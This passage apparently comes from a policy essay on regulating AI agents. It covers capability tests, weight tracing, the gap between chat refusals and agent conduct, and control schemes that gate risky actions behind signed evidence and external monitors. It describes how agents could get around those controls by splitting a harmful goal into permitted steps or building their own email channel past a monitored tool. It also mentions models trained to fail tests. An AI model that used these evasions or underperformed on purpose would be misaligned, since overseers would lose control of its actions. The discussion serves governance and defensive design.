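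The choice of tasks may matter more than their length. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met its standard for employees. In METR's November tests, models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

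Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published for research work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. The ratios are rough, because they compare an extrapolation with messier work that each company measured in its own way. They still suggest that a clause could cover most leading models if its test listed software repairs, but almost none if it listed research projects that take just as long.

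A legislature should therefore choose tasks that resemble the harm it fears. If it is worried about automated hacking, it should not exempt a model just because the model has poor judgement about research projects. The regulator would have to keep the actual tasks private so that developers couldn't train a model to fail them, but it could publish examples and the scoring rules to give companies fair notice.

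### Lawful conversions and identical copies

Most people who turn a model into an agent have a lawful purpose, usually writing software, while few people who buy a switch to make a pistol fully automatic do. A ban on every covered model would therefore stop far more useful work than crime. Useful and criminal agents would often run on the same model in the same harness.

The usual reply is that coverage needn't mean a ban. Gun kits are still legal, and chemical law applies lighter controls to substances that industry needs. A covered model could trigger only a duty to test it, report the results and protect the weights, with stricter duties for the few models whose tasks came close to serious harm. This would greatly reduce the burden on lawful users, but also the benefit, since reporting to a regulator doesn't stop a fraudster from using the model.

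Models have no equivalent of the serial numbers that help police trace guns. Every copy of a model's weights is identical, so a number in the file would identify the model but not the person who downloaded it, who could delete the number anyway. If police found an agent emptying bank accounts and learned that it ran on Qwen3.8-27B, they would still know almost nothing about who had started it.

API providers can keep records that serve the same purpose, because each request comes from an account. For open weights, tracing has to start from what the agent used, such as a rented server, an email address or a bank account. The clause can matter only before the developer publishes the weights, when a bad test result could still delay or prevent the release.

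### Answers and conduct

A chatbot's safe answers are weak evidence that an agent built on the same model will act safely. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* cites experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. In another study it cites, standard safety training made a badly behaved model act well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary.

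Conduct can also change between harnesses. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five harnesses on 156 cases involving banking conduct rules. Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of the cases correctly when the harness included a reviewer, but 82.1% when the model had to search for the bank's policy. It fell from the most compliant of the four models to the least. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the choice of harness made no detectable difference. The overall evidence that the harness affects some models more than others fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

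The draft clause avoids part of this problem because it tests the converted agent rather than the chatbot's answers. But it tests only whether the agent can finish the work, and a very capable agent may be careful or reckless. A regulator could also test conduct in several harnesses, though the result would be less reliable than the finding about ability. If a model completes a task in one harness, a customer can use that harness and expect similar success. Good conduct there gives much less assurance about conduct in another harness, which a customer may write specifically to remove the reviewer.

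### Regulating actions instead

Some researchers would leave the model alone and control what an agent does with it. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, observes that society doesn't supervise a doctor's thoughts. It requires evidence from independent sources before a pharmacist hands over a controlled drug. He proposes the same for AI agents, which could plan freely but would have no power to carry out certain high-risk actions themselves. An agent that wanted to release new software to the public would proceed as follows:

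1. The agent declares the action to a control program, which issues a unique identifier and a list of the evidence required.
2. The agent asks separate services to confirm that the software passed its tests, that two people approved the code and that a scan found no serious security flaws.
3. Each service signs its answer with a secret key that the agent doesn't have. The answer includes the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse it for another release.
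4. The control program checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule. If the evidence is complete, it releases the software or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so, and it records the decision.

This approach avoids most of the problems with the draft clause. It needs no definition of an agent, because it can require the same evidence from a person, a chatbot's user or a fully automatic system, and it doesn't become obsolete as models improve. It also works for open-weight models, as long as someone other than the agent's owner controls the action. For example, a bank can demand evidence before a large transfer without knowing which model requested it.

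Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits. The rule covers only actions designated as risky. A service can sign a false statement if an attacker has taken it over. Collecting evidence is too burdensome for routine work. Most importantly, an agent can divide a harmful goal into steps that each meet the requirements.

Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank whose advisers must not give its traders confidential information about deals. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then asks a trading agent for help. Each step is allowed on its own, but together they may break that rule. Kaptein and colleagues would have an external monitor judge each proposed step in light of everything the agents have done so far. They warn against relying on human approval for this, because a fleet of agents can generate more requests than people can properly review.

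This kind of monitor suits a company that wants to control its own agents. Even then, an agent that can write code might build its own way to send email, bypassing the tool the monitor watches. A criminal would not install the monitor, so society would have to rely on banks, pharmacies and other gatekeepers to refuse the final action.

Many harmful actions have no gatekeeper. Someone can run an open-weight model at home and have it search stolen files for blackmail material, or look for flaws in a hospital's software. The agent needs no licence, payment or signed evidence to do this, or to break into the hospital's systems if it finds a flaw.
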